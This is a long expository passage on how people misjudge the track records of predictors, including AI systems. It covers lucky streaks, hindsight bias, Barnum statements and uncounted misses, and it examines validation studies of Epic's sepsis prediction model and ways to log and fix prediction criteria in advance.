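Correct advice raised trust more when participants had first chosen the wrong picture (1.9 points) than when they had already chosen the right one (1.2 points). The researchers also predicted that wrong advice would reduce trust more when participants had been right at first. Trust did fall further in that case, by 5.0 points compared with 4.2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

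Yang and colleagues describe these comparisons with one's own performance as a bias, but they may be partly sensible. A correct answer from the aid is stronger evidence of its ability when the participant found the picture hard to recognize than when the participant found it easy. The outcome comparison has a different weakness because participants chose whether to follow the advice. Those who followed a wrong recommendation may have been less sure of their memory, or more trusting of the aid, than those who rejected it. Randomly assigning the final outcome would separate its effect from these differences.

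### Why failures can outweigh successes

In the same experiment, wrong advice lowered trust two to three times as much as correct advice raised it. For example, when both the first and the final answers were wrong, wrong advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and correct advice raised it by 1.6. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments with the same pattern. In one, Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurization plant and rate their trust after each trial. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked and fell sharply after each of its two faults.

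Reacting more strongly to a miss than to a hit is not necessarily a bias, because Bayes' rule also gives a miss more weight. If a good aid is right 90 percent of the time and a useless one is right half the time, one miss offsets the evidence from almost three hits. This comparison is only rough, because trust scales don't measure odds. Still, average trust ended up in a sensible order after 40 trials, at 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were 70, 80 and 90 percent accurate.

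People can also react too strongly to failure. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term *algorithm aversion* for the tendency to prefer human forecasters to algorithms even when the algorithms are more accurate, especially after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. This tendency works against the inflated trust that lucky runs produce. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the reverse, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people sometimes prefer algorithmic to human judgment, particularly when the task seems objective or the algorithm competent.

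The participants in Herold and colleagues' experiment showed little aversion to AI. After receiving feedback on how well they had judged the records, not on the AI's accuracy, they chose whether a person or an AI would supply the next one. About 80 percent of those who had seen only dice chose AI, as did 75 to 88 percent of those who had seen human records. Among those who had already seen AI records, 47 percent chose AI after discouraging feedback and 65 percent after encouraging feedback. Curiosity about a new source may explain some of these choices.

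The same person can show both inflated trust and algorithm aversion, because both involve drawing large conclusions from a few results. People place too much trust in a predictor that starts with five hits, and may give up on an equally good one that starts with two misses. In the original coin-flip experiment, students were much less likely to buy a prediction in the fourth and fifth rounds if the one they had just bought was wrong.

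Dropping predictors after early failures also makes the survivors' records misleading, because it selects for lucky successes. Suppose an organization tries many predictors, each right 70 percent of the time, and keeps only those that get their first five predictions right. About one in six will pass with a perfect record, but they will still be right only 70 percent of the time afterwards.

### Testing the explanations

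In 1971, psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *law of small numbers*, the mistaken belief that even a small sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. Economist Matthew Rabin turned this into a model that can produce both fallacies. In Powdthavee and Riyanto's summary, people think of coin flips as draws from an urn in which nothing drawn is put back. If the urn holds two heads and two tails, drawing a head leaves one head among three, so a second head seems to have a one-in-three chance instead of one in two.

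Someone who thinks this way about flips will also be too impressed by a predictor. A guesser has a 1 in 4 chance of getting two predictions right, but someone reasoning from the urn thinks it is 1 in 6. If they are deciding whether the predictor is perfect or just guessing, two correct predictions multiply their odds that it is perfect by 6 instead of 4. The same mistaken idea of chance leads people to expect a coin to reverse and to believe in a predictor that is repeatedly right, as the coin-flip students did.

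Experience may not correct the mistake. Herold and colleagues cite one reason from Miller and Sanjurjo's (2018) work on short random sequences. For each possible sequence of three fair coin flips, one can calculate the share of heads among the flips that follow a head. The average of these shares is 5/12, less than half, excluding the two sequences in which no flip follows a head. A person who remembers many short runs in this way will seem to see more reversals than continuations, even though the coin is fair.

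Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos extended the model in 2010 to cases where people think the success rate might change over time. In their model, people expect a reversal after a short run of successes, but a longer run convinces them the rate has risen. The model assumes people are unsure how the outcomes arise, so it predicts no hot-hand belief when the process is obviously random.

Powdthavee and Riyanto think their results contradict that assumption, because students paid for predictions of a fair coin. But the students were unsure where the predictions came from, and that may have been enough to make them pay. Students in the 2024 study bought fewer predictions after the explanation, which would support this reading if the groups were larger. Their bets on the coin also changed direction as the model predicts. They were 16 percentage points less likely to bet on heads after two heads in a row,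 and 14 points more likely after four. However, only 74 students saw four heads, and everyone in a session saw the same flips, so this result depends on a handful of coin sequences.

A third explanation is perceived agency. People may expect runs to continue when they think someone is trying to succeed, and to reverse when they think the process is mechanical. Herold and colleagues favor this explanation, describing AI as "quasi-human" in their participants' minds. Their comparison of AI with people is fair because the instructions for those two groups were nearly identical. But their comparison of AI with dice changed both the source and the task, since the AI predicted stocks and the dice had to land above a threshold. People may have reacted more to the AI's record because forecasting sounds like a skill, whether or not they thought of the AI as an agent.

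Some evidence also fits poorly with explanations based on agency. ScienceBlog reports a study in PNAS Nexus in which people expected past performance to continue, and acted on that expectation, even with real random devices. The envelopes in the coin-flip experiments came with no description of a predictor. Powdthavee and Riyanto suggest that the students imagined an invisible one, but did not measure whether anyone did.

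The law of small numbers explains the most with the fewest assumptions, since it covers both the coin and the envelopes. It does not explain why identical records had different effects when people thought they came from dice, so beliefs about the source must also matter.

### Professional overseers

None of these experiments tested people who oversee predictors for a living. Both coin-flip studies used students, Herold and colleagues used online volunteers, and Yang and colleagues gave adults with an average age of 23 a memory task that the researchers call fairly simple. The stakes were a few dollars or pounds. The experiments show that chance success can change judgments, but their percentages do not apply to a nurse using a sepsis program or a loan officer using a credit score.

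Professional experience might or might not reduce the effect. A nurse who knows how rare sepsis is has better information than a student with an unexplained envelope. But ScienceBlog notes that professional basketball coaches change strategy more often after close losses than after close wins, even though luck plays a large part in close results. That evidence is about the coaches' own decisions, not advice from a machine.

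Participants in the coin-flip and memory experiments also learned each result within moments, whereas an overseer may wait months for a result or never get one. Jones and colleagues have compared advice with and without feedback. A radiology study began with ten correct suggestions from the software, which is closer to a lucky start at work. A direct test would give professionals equally accurate predictors, randomly assign some of the professionals a lucky first week, and measure how often each group followed the advice a month later.

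## Writing down the prediction before the outcome is known

The experiments on streaks used outcomes that nobody could dispute, such as a coin landing heads. Most predictions that an overseer has to judge are vaguer. Someone must decide whether "high risk", "soon" or "a limited strike" came true, usually after learning what happened. If the overseer defines these terms in writing beforehand, much less is left to decide afterward.

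### How readers turn misses into hits

Readers can reinterpret the chatbots' answers about Iran in several ways to fit the outcome. They can stretch the terms, as people did when they accepted a joint attack on Iran's leaders as the limited US strike Grok had described. If American forces had only shot down an Iranian drone on February 28, someone could have called that close enough to a strike. Readers can also be lenient about the date. If the attack had come on March 10, Claude's answer of March 7 or 8 would have looked only slightly early. And when a predictor makes several hedged statements, readers can quote whichever one fits.

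Each concession makes it easier for a guesser to score a hit. If the chance of an attack is 4 percent each day, a correct date can multiply the odds of skill by at most 25. If dates one day off also count, the guesser has a 12 percent chance of a hit and the maximum falls to about 8. If dates up to a week off count, the chance is 60 percent and the maximum is below 2. Hedging has a similar effect. If a guesser makes three unrelated statements that each have a 30 percent chance of coming true, at least one will come true about 66 percent of the time.

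The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years, and in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he described how they defended the ones that failed. Some said they had been almost right. An expert who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could point to the coup of August 1991, which collapsed within days but might have succeeded. Others said that only the timing was wrong and the event would still happen. Such defenses are sometimes true, but a fair judge would also have to ask which successful forecasts had nearly failed, and few forecasters volunteer those.

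People can feel vindicated by an event that none of them foresaw. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that American liberals in the 1980s feared President Reagan was driving the Soviets back toward Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would not change. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, yet afterwards almost everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for example, said their policies had forced the Soviets to transform.

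Tetlock's questions left experts less room to reinterpret their forecasts afterward. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes how experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. An expert who put eight points on the top band could still explain away growth of 2 percent, but could not deny having put most of the points on the wrong band.

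### What hindsight does to evidence and memory

People also reinterpret predictions without meaning to. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) contains the first controlled experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read about 150 words describing an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the war ended. Four other groups read the same text with an extra sentence that presented a different outcome to each group as the true one, so three of the four received a false ending.

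| Outcome of the war | Average probability from students not told the outcome | From students told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 students, but Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students who believed an outcome had occurred gave it a higher average probability. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

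The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of the passage's statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" on a seven-point scale. Those who didn't know the outcome rated it 4.28, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. An overseer who rereads a chatbot's long answer after the event may likewise notice mainly the sentences that point to what happened.

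In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 percentage points more likely than uninformed students had. The difference from the first experiment's 10.8 points was not statistically significant.

In a further study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested memory directly. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the probability of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. The researchers could detect this only because they had kept the original answers.

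Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although an exploratory analysis combining all the comparisons found a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, Pinto (2024), also examined depressive symptoms and describes its result in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues, so the two may share data. None of these results applies to the study of remembered predictions, which is closer to an overseer's situation. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's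 retrospective, says later researchers have found the bias in experiments and in practical work such as medical diagnosis and court cases.

Telling people about the bias does not seem to help. According to *I knew it all along*, the bias persisted in a 1977 study by Fischhoff even when participants knew about it and were told to avoid it. Fischhoff's retrospective also concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct what they thought at the time might reduce the bias. With a dated record, the overseer at least does not have to remember what the prediction said.

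### Statements that fit almost anyone

A recorded prediction is of little use if it could hardly have failed. Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes a personality test that Forer, a psychologist, gave the 39 students in his introductory class. A week later, he gave each student a typed sketch with the student's name on it. All the sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements came from an astrology book sold at a newsstand. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or 5. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true.

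One statement described the reader as sociable at some times and reserved at others, and 34 students accepted it. A forecast that markets will be "volatile, with periods of calm" covers both outcomes in the same way. Forer's main concern, however, was that the students then credited the test. All but one rated it 4 or 5, and these ratings were not significantly related to how many statements a student had accepted. The most critical student marked only five statements as true and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4.

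Forer also found that his students misremembered their own ratings. Three weeks after revealing the trick, he told them he had erased the names from their rating sheets and asked them to write down their ratings from memory. Of the 32 students present, 16 had given the sketch a 5, but only 8 remembered doing so. Nobody remembered rating the sketch higher than they had.

The students may not have been gullible. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed the research that followed and pointed out that people accept many such statements because the statements are true of them. In some studies, participants rated a general sketch as accurate but, when asked directly, recognized that it didn't describe them as unique individuals. An overseer can similarly ask whether an alert would have fitted the patient in the next bed, as well as whether it fitted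 the patient who triggered it.

Dickson and Kelly also found that people accept flattering sketches more readily than unflattering ones, and that those who find a sketch accurate gain faith in the test behind it. But the effect of flattery is hard to isolate because, as they note, making a statement more favorable also changes how many people it is true of.

### Belief in made-up AI predictions

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, looked for a similar effect with AI. Their 238 participants completed sham astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. Each then received made-up predictions about their future investing, attributed to an AI, to astrology and to personality psychology. On seven-point scales, participants rated how valid, reliable, useful and personalized each prediction seemed.

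In the researchers' model, the estimated validity rating of the AI prediction was 5.10 for the reference group, who received positive predictions. Ratings for astrology were 0.66 points lower, and those for personality psychology were about the same as for AI. People who believed one source tended to believe the others. With other measures held constant, each extra point for the astrological prediction was associated with 0.31 more points for the AI prediction, and each extra point for the personality prediction with 0.46 more. People with a stronger belief in the paranormal or a more positive attitude to AI also tended to rate the AI prediction as more valid. A preference for analytical thinking was not significantly related to the AI prediction's rating.

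These correlations do not show that superstition makes people trust AI. The same participants rated all three predictions, so anyone who tends to rate things highly would have rated all three highly. People interested in investing also found the predictions more believable, whatever the source. Participants answered the gullibility questions after rating the predictions, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this order may have influenced the answers. The ratings also measure how convincing a prediction seemed, not whether anyone later counted it as a hit.

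In one experimental comparison, Lee and colleagues randomly gave half the participants positive predictions and half negative ones. The negative group rated validity 1.19 points lower, a larger gap than that between AI and astrology. Flattery may explain the difference, but Dickson and Kelly's caution applies here too, because the positive predictions may have described more of the participants correctly.

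### Why explanations do not fix a prediction's meaning

An overseer might hope that a system's explanations would make clear what its predictions meant. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) studied how such explanations affect people's beliefs. Online participants acted as investors who saw up to ten personal characteristics of a borrower and decided whether to risk 10 units of money. If the borrower repaid, the investor ended up with 20 units, and otherwise with none. Midway through, one group began to see an AI's predictions, while another also saw how much each characteristic had counted for or against repayment. Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs and investment decisions before and after this stage.

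The explanations changed how participants weighed the characteristics, but participants adjusted their beliefs unevenly. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to absorb information that agrees with existing beliefs and discount information that conflicts with them. If so, an investor who already thinks older borrowers are reliable will learn more from an explanation in which age counts in a borrower's favor than from one in which it counts against the borrower.

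The experiment concerned beliefs about borrowers, so it is only indirect evidence about rereading predictions. But it suggests that explanations can give an overseer more details to choose from selectively. If a borrower defaults after the AI predicted repayment, a loan officer who likes the system can recall that it had counted the borrower's short credit history as a risk, even though its prediction was wrong. An overseer can study the explanation for other purposes, but should ignore it when deciding whether the prediction came true.

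### Fixing the terms in advance

A prediction needs more than a date to be testable. The table below turns a vague hospital alert, "patient at high risk of deterioration", into a testable prediction. The entries are examples, and a hospital would choose its own.

| What to fix | Entry for the alert |
|---|---|
| Event | Unplanned transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death |
| Population | Adults on the general wards, except those receiving end-of-life care |
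| Threshold | A risk score of 70 or more; only the first such score in a hospital stay counts |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the score |
| Probability | 10 percent |
| Source | The hospital's transfer, resuscitation and death records |
| Person who settles it | A clinician from another ward who has not seen the scores |
| Timestamp | The time of the score and the software version, in a log that neither the vendor nor the ward can edit |
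| Ambiguous cases | A transfer that staff arranged before the alert does not count; if the records leave doubt, a second clinician decides, also without seeing the scores |

The person who judges whether the predicted outcome occurred should not know what the system predicted. A doctor who knows that an alert fired may look harder for signs of trouble and describe a routine transfer as an emergency. To prevent this, someone else can mix the records of patients with and without alerts and remove every mention of the scores, including indirect ones such as "called to see patient after alert". If there are too many cases to review, a random sample is enough.

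The timestamp should cover everything that could change the prediction. For a chatbot, that includes the exact prompt and the full answer, since Claude and ChatGPT both changed their answers about Iran when the newspaper pressed them. The log must include every prediction from the start, or it will omit the misses.

Forecasting platforms and clinical trials both have rules of this kind. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, each question has resolution criteria that state what must happen, by when, and often which source will be used to decide the answer. The site can resolve a question as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the wording is defective, and forecasters receive no score in either case. In a clinical trial, the researchers register a primary outcome before they enroll the first patient, including how and when they will measure it. Many trials also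 have a committee judge doubtful outcomes without knowing which treatment each patient received.

The platform's approach suits one-off events such as an attack on Iran. Most of the work is anticipating odd cases, such as whether a cyberattack counts as a strike or which time zone determines the date. The people who resolve such questions can usually see the forecasts, so the safeguard is public criteria rather than blinding. The trial's approach suits repeated predictions such as ward alerts, because one definition applies to hundreds of patients and blinding is practical.

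A platform can drop a defective question without much harm, but a hospital that dropped every unclear case might discard mostly false alarms and make the system look better than it is. The hospital should decide beforehand how to count unclear cases, as the trial did. The overseer should also tally them, since a large number means that the definition needs work before the next round.

### How the hit rate falls as the definition tightens

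Suppose the software raises alerts for 1,000 patients, and the hospital compares them with 1,000 patients on the same wards who had no alert. These invented figures show how often each group would meet four definitions of deterioration:

| What counts as deterioration | Patients with an alert | Patients without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded worsening before discharge | 80% | 62% |
| Any recorded worsening within 24 hours | 45% | 30% |
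| Emergency team call, unplanned transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death within 24 hours | 20% | 5% |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death within 24 hours | 8% | 1% |

A vendor could use the first, looser definition to advertise that the alert is right 80 percent of the time. But most patients have a bad hour at some point in their stay, so 62 percent of those without an alert also meet that definition. Under the strictest definition, the alert is right only 8 percent of the time, but patients with an alert are eight times as likely as the others to have the event. The looser definition makes the alert look more accurate but obscures most of its ability to identify patients at higher risk.

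The comparison assumes that the alerts did not change what happened to the patients, which may be false if staff respond to the alerts. It also assumes that the hospital chose its definition before calculating any of the rows. Anyone who calculates all four rows and then picks one is choosing the best of several attempts, like a company that tests many versions of its predictor and publishes one result.

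The stated probability lets the hospital judge whether the alert has failed, but only across a group of patients. No single outcome can refute a forecast of 10 percent, because nine in ten such patients should be fine. If the true rate were 10 percent and patients' outcomes were independent, 100 alerts would produce eight or fewer events about 32 percent of the time, so eight events would be unremarkable. With 1,000 alerts, 80 or fewer events would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so 80 events would give the hospital good reason to think that the software overstates the risk.

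### Warnings that resist a definition

When an experienced nurse says that a patient "doesn't look right", a doctor would be wise to check, even though the nurse has named no event, deadline or probability. Strict criteria seem to exclude such warnings, and an AI system may produce useful ones too. A warning can also be right even if none of the events in a narrow definition occur. If treatment on the ward stabilizes the patient, the hospital's records will show no transfer, arrest or death.

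The objection is sound when it comes to acting on warnings. An overseer can check on a patient because of a vague alert without counting that alert as a hit in the system's record. Checking takes little effort, so the warning doesn't have to be very reliable to justify it. The overseer needs the stricter standard when deciding how far to trust the system in future, especially before letting its alerts replace someone's judgment.

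Many qualitative warnings can also be tested fairly, even when the outcome is not a number or a death. Two clinicians who have not seen the alerts could read each patient's notes and judge whether the patient needed a change of treatment within 24 hours. Their judgment would be less consistent than a transfer record, but it would include patients who needed a change of treatment and recovered on the ward. Tetlock's questions were also fairly coarse, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position after an election. The hospital could name one primary outcome and list others as secondary, as trials do, provided that it reports all of them.

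Some warnings will not fit any definition written in advance, because they concern a danger that nobody has thought of. The overseer can still judge such a warning on the facts it cites and on the harm that ignoring it could cause. If the warning later seems to have come true, the overseer should record it separately from the scored predictions, along with the other unscored warnings the system gave in the same period.

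## Counting the misses as well as the hits

A clear definition lets an overseer mark each prediction right or wrong, but a record that leaves out the wrong ones will still make the predictor look more accurate than it is. Misses get left out in three ways: people remember them less well than hits, nobody checks what happened when the system raised no alarm, or somebody knows about a miss and doesn't report it. A log keeps misses from being forgotten, but it can't include outcomes that nobody checked.

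### Seeing links that the data do not contain

*Illusory correlation* is perceiving a link between two things that are unrelated, more weakly related than they seem, or related in the opposite direction. The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman demonstrated it in the 1960s with tests that clinicians relied on at the time. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes the first of these studies, on the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws a man, a woman and themselves, and the clinician infers personality traits from the drawings. When the Chapmans asked clinical psychologists which features went with which traits, 91 percent named unusual eyes as a sign of suspiciousness and 82 percent named a large or emphasized head as a sign of intelligence. Many earlier studies had found that these signs did not indicate those traits.

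The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the person who drew it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. They had paired the statements with the drawings at random, yet the students reported the same links the clinicians had. In 1969, the Chapmans found the same pattern with the Rorschach inkblot test.

Training does little to stop people from seeing links that don't exist. Watts and colleagues also describe a 1976 experiment by Dowling and Graham, who paired the names of scales from a personality questionnaire with statements about behavior. Undergraduates saw a nonexistent link for 6 of the 10 statements, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw one for 9 of the 10. The graduate students probably had firmer expectations about what each scale should measure.

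People can keep using a worthless predictor for a long time this way. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) proposes illusory correlation as one reason people still use handwriting to judge personality. The study's participants knew nothing about graphology and studied handwriting samples that the researchers had paired with made-up personality profiles.

Watts and colleagues attribute the effect largely to uneven attention. People remember a full moon on the night of a crime, which fits a familiar belief, but they barely notice one on a quiet night. In one survey, 49 percent of college students believed that strange occurrences go with the full moon, but a meta-analysis of 37 studies found no such relation.

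Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) asked people to guess whether each of a series of good or bad behaviors came from a large group or a small one. Participants linked the more common kind of behavior with the larger group, both in their guesses during the task and in their memories afterward, whether or not they got feedback. Staff on a ward where alerts and emergencies are both rare might likewise link alerts with emergencies, even if they remembered every case.

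There is little direct evidence on whether people remember an AI's hits better than its misses. The experiments above used drawings, questionnaires, handwriting and descriptions of behavior, so applying their results to a nurse using a risk score is a guess. People might even remember misses better, since wrong advice lowered trust more than correct advice raised it in Yang and colleagues' memory task. But those participants learned the result of every trial immediately. On a ward, a false alarm usually ends with nothing happening, and when a patient collapses without an alert, staff may not think of the lack of an alert as a prediction. People seem most likely to overlook these misses, and an overseer who counts them doesn't need to know how well staff remember them.

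### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even someone with a perfect memory can recall only the outcomes they observed. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarize their 1978 argument about why people stay confident in poor judgment. Research had found that clinicians kept trusting their predictions even when these had low or zero validity. Einhorn and Hogarth attributed this partly to the fact that people act on positive predictions, and those actions determine which outcomes they see. For example, an employer sees how the people they hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed.

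Suppose 70 percent of all applicants would do a job well, and the employer selects among them with a worthless test. About 70 percent of those hired will do well, so the employer may conclude that the test works. About 70 percent of the rejected applicants would have done well too, but the employer never finds that out. Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this process, in which feedback depends on the base rate, the share of people selected and the effects of the action itself. In their model, people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgment, and remain so, under a wide range of conditions.

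A hospital can look up what happened to patients who got no alert, but a lender can't see whether the applicants its credit program rejected would have repaid, because they never got the loan. The lender can learn about such applicants only by approving some of them. Einhorn and Hogarth illustrate the cost of such a test with a waiter who gives his best service to the customers he expects to tip well. To test his predictions separately from the effect of his service, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, which would cost him money if his predictions were good.

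Evidence suggests that selective feedback does not always mislead people. *Constructivist Coding* reports that people who learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse for it. They seemed to use their general knowledge of the task to fill in the outcomes they hadn't seen. That works if the knowledge is sound. But someone overseeing an opaque predictor has little basis for guessing how often it is wrong when it raises no alert, and may assume that it is about as reliable in those cases as its alerts appear to be.

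People also keep misses private, often without meaning to deceive anyone. A hospital that tries a program for three months, dislikes it and switches it off has little reason to write a paper about it. Other hospitals then read mainly about places where the program did well.

### How a useless alert produces ten successes

A two-by-two table includes every case. Suppose a hospital follows 1,000 patients, of whom 50 deteriorate, and its software raises an alert for 200.

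| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| No alert | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Staff can recall ten patients whom the software flagged before they got worse, and each makes a good story. But those ten were only 5 percent of the 200 patients flagged. Of the 800 patients not flagged, 40 got worse, which is also 5 percent. Flagged patients were therefore no more likely to deteriorate than the others, and the hospital would have done as well by picking 200 names at random.

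*Sensitivity* is the share of actual cases that the alert caught, here 10 of 50, or 20 percent. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that were right, here 10 of 200, or 5 percent. Neither figure is enough to judge an alert. Software that flagged every patient would have a sensitivity of 100 percent, and a positive predictive value of 5 percent would be impressive if only 1 in 1,000 of the other patients deteriorated. The overseer has to compare the two rows. Of the 800 patients the software did not flag, 760, or 95 percent, stayed well, which is the same share as among all the patients.

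A ward that reviews only its alerts fills in only the top row of the table. It can calculate the positive predictive value, but not the sensitivity, and it can't tell whether 5 percent is better than nothing. A ward that keeps only its success stories fills in a single cell. Einhorn and Hogarth note that turning a count into a probability requires attention to the times the event did not occur, which puts an extra burden on memory. "It caught ten patients" is easier to remember than "it caught ten in 200 alerts and missed 40."

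If the same 200 alerts had included 30 of the 50 patients, the rates would be 15 percent with an alert and 2.5 percent without. The alert would then be useful, although 170 of the 200 would still be false alarms.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose electronic health records many US hospitals use, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the hospitalizations. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the software raised alerts for 18 percent of patients but missed 67 percent of those who had sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12 percent had sepsis.

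These alerts were weak but better than chance. About 12 percent of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 5 percent of those without one. The alerts caught a third of sepsis cases, while random alerts for 18 percent of patients would have caught only about 18 percent. Still, staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the alerts missed two-thirds of cases.

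The result was also well below Epic's own. The usual measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system would give 1. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The review pooled three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

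Much of the gap may come from how each side counted sepsis cases. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers objected to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis, without accusing the company of an error. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, describes Epic's definition as based on treatment, while the Michigan team used diagnostic criteria from public health agencies. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as a predictor. To the extent that antibiotics raised a patient's score, a high score might have shown only that a doctor already suspected an infection.

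Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it by outside researchers at four health systems.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis prediction model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham health system without showing clinicians the scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran a similar hidden test at three hospitals around Boston, using the version of the model without local tuning.

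| Study | Version | Hospital visits | AUC per visit | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, tuned | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, tuned | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, untuned | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The sensitivities depend on where each team set the alert threshold, so they can't be used to rank the hospitals. The second version is clearly better than the first. When Wong and colleagues set both versions to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of the new version's alerts were correct, depending on the site, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old one. Epic's own AUC figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, also held up this time.

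### How misses leave through the denominator

Even these careful studies had to decide which cases to count. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where 30 percent were excluded, the software flagged 60 percent of the remaining cases, so it gave a usable warning in only about 42 percent of all cases.

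The study's definition of sepsis also required doctors to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis and nobody treated it, the study counted the absence of an alert as correct. Alerts could also have raised the number of recorded cases by prompting doctors to order the tests needed to record one. Wong and colleagues found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version came into use, which suggests this effect was small.

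Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same stored scores and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. This variation is another reason to choose the definition in advance.

The results also depend on whether a study counts patients or individual predictions, because the software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues found about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted patients and about 24 when they counted predictions, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. For patients who developed sepsis, the per-patient method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and discarded any earlier false alarms. The AUC fell less in the other two studies, and Dutta and colleagues still measured 0.84 for individual predictions over eight hours. The lack of local tuning may explain part of the difference. The per-patient figure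 is useful for deciding whether to put someone on a watch list, but a nurse who has to answer every alert needs the per-prediction figure.

### Keeping a complete record

The overseer should log every prediction and every time the system gives none. A hospital can do this as the hidden tests do, by storing every score for every patient, whether or not it would have set off an alert, and showing clinicians none of them until the test is over. For a chatbot, the log should include every question asked and every refusal to answer. It should therefore include Claude's and Gemini's first replies about Iran, which gave no date, as well as Grok's prediction of February 28.

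Before looking at any results, the overseer should fix the denominator by writing down which patients count, whether the unit is a patient, an alert or a score, and which cases to exclude. Some exclusions are reasonable, but the report should give the number of excluded cases and show the result with those cases counted as misses.

After updating a model, a developer should keep a separate record for each version and delete none of them. Separate records are fair because the old version's misses may not reflect how the new one performs, as the improvement in Epic's model shows. The old records still matter because old versions stay in use. In August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 organizations used Epic's second version and more than 100 still used the first. An abandoned model's record should include the date and the reason for dropping it, since a developer who retires every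 model after a bad month will always have a good current record.

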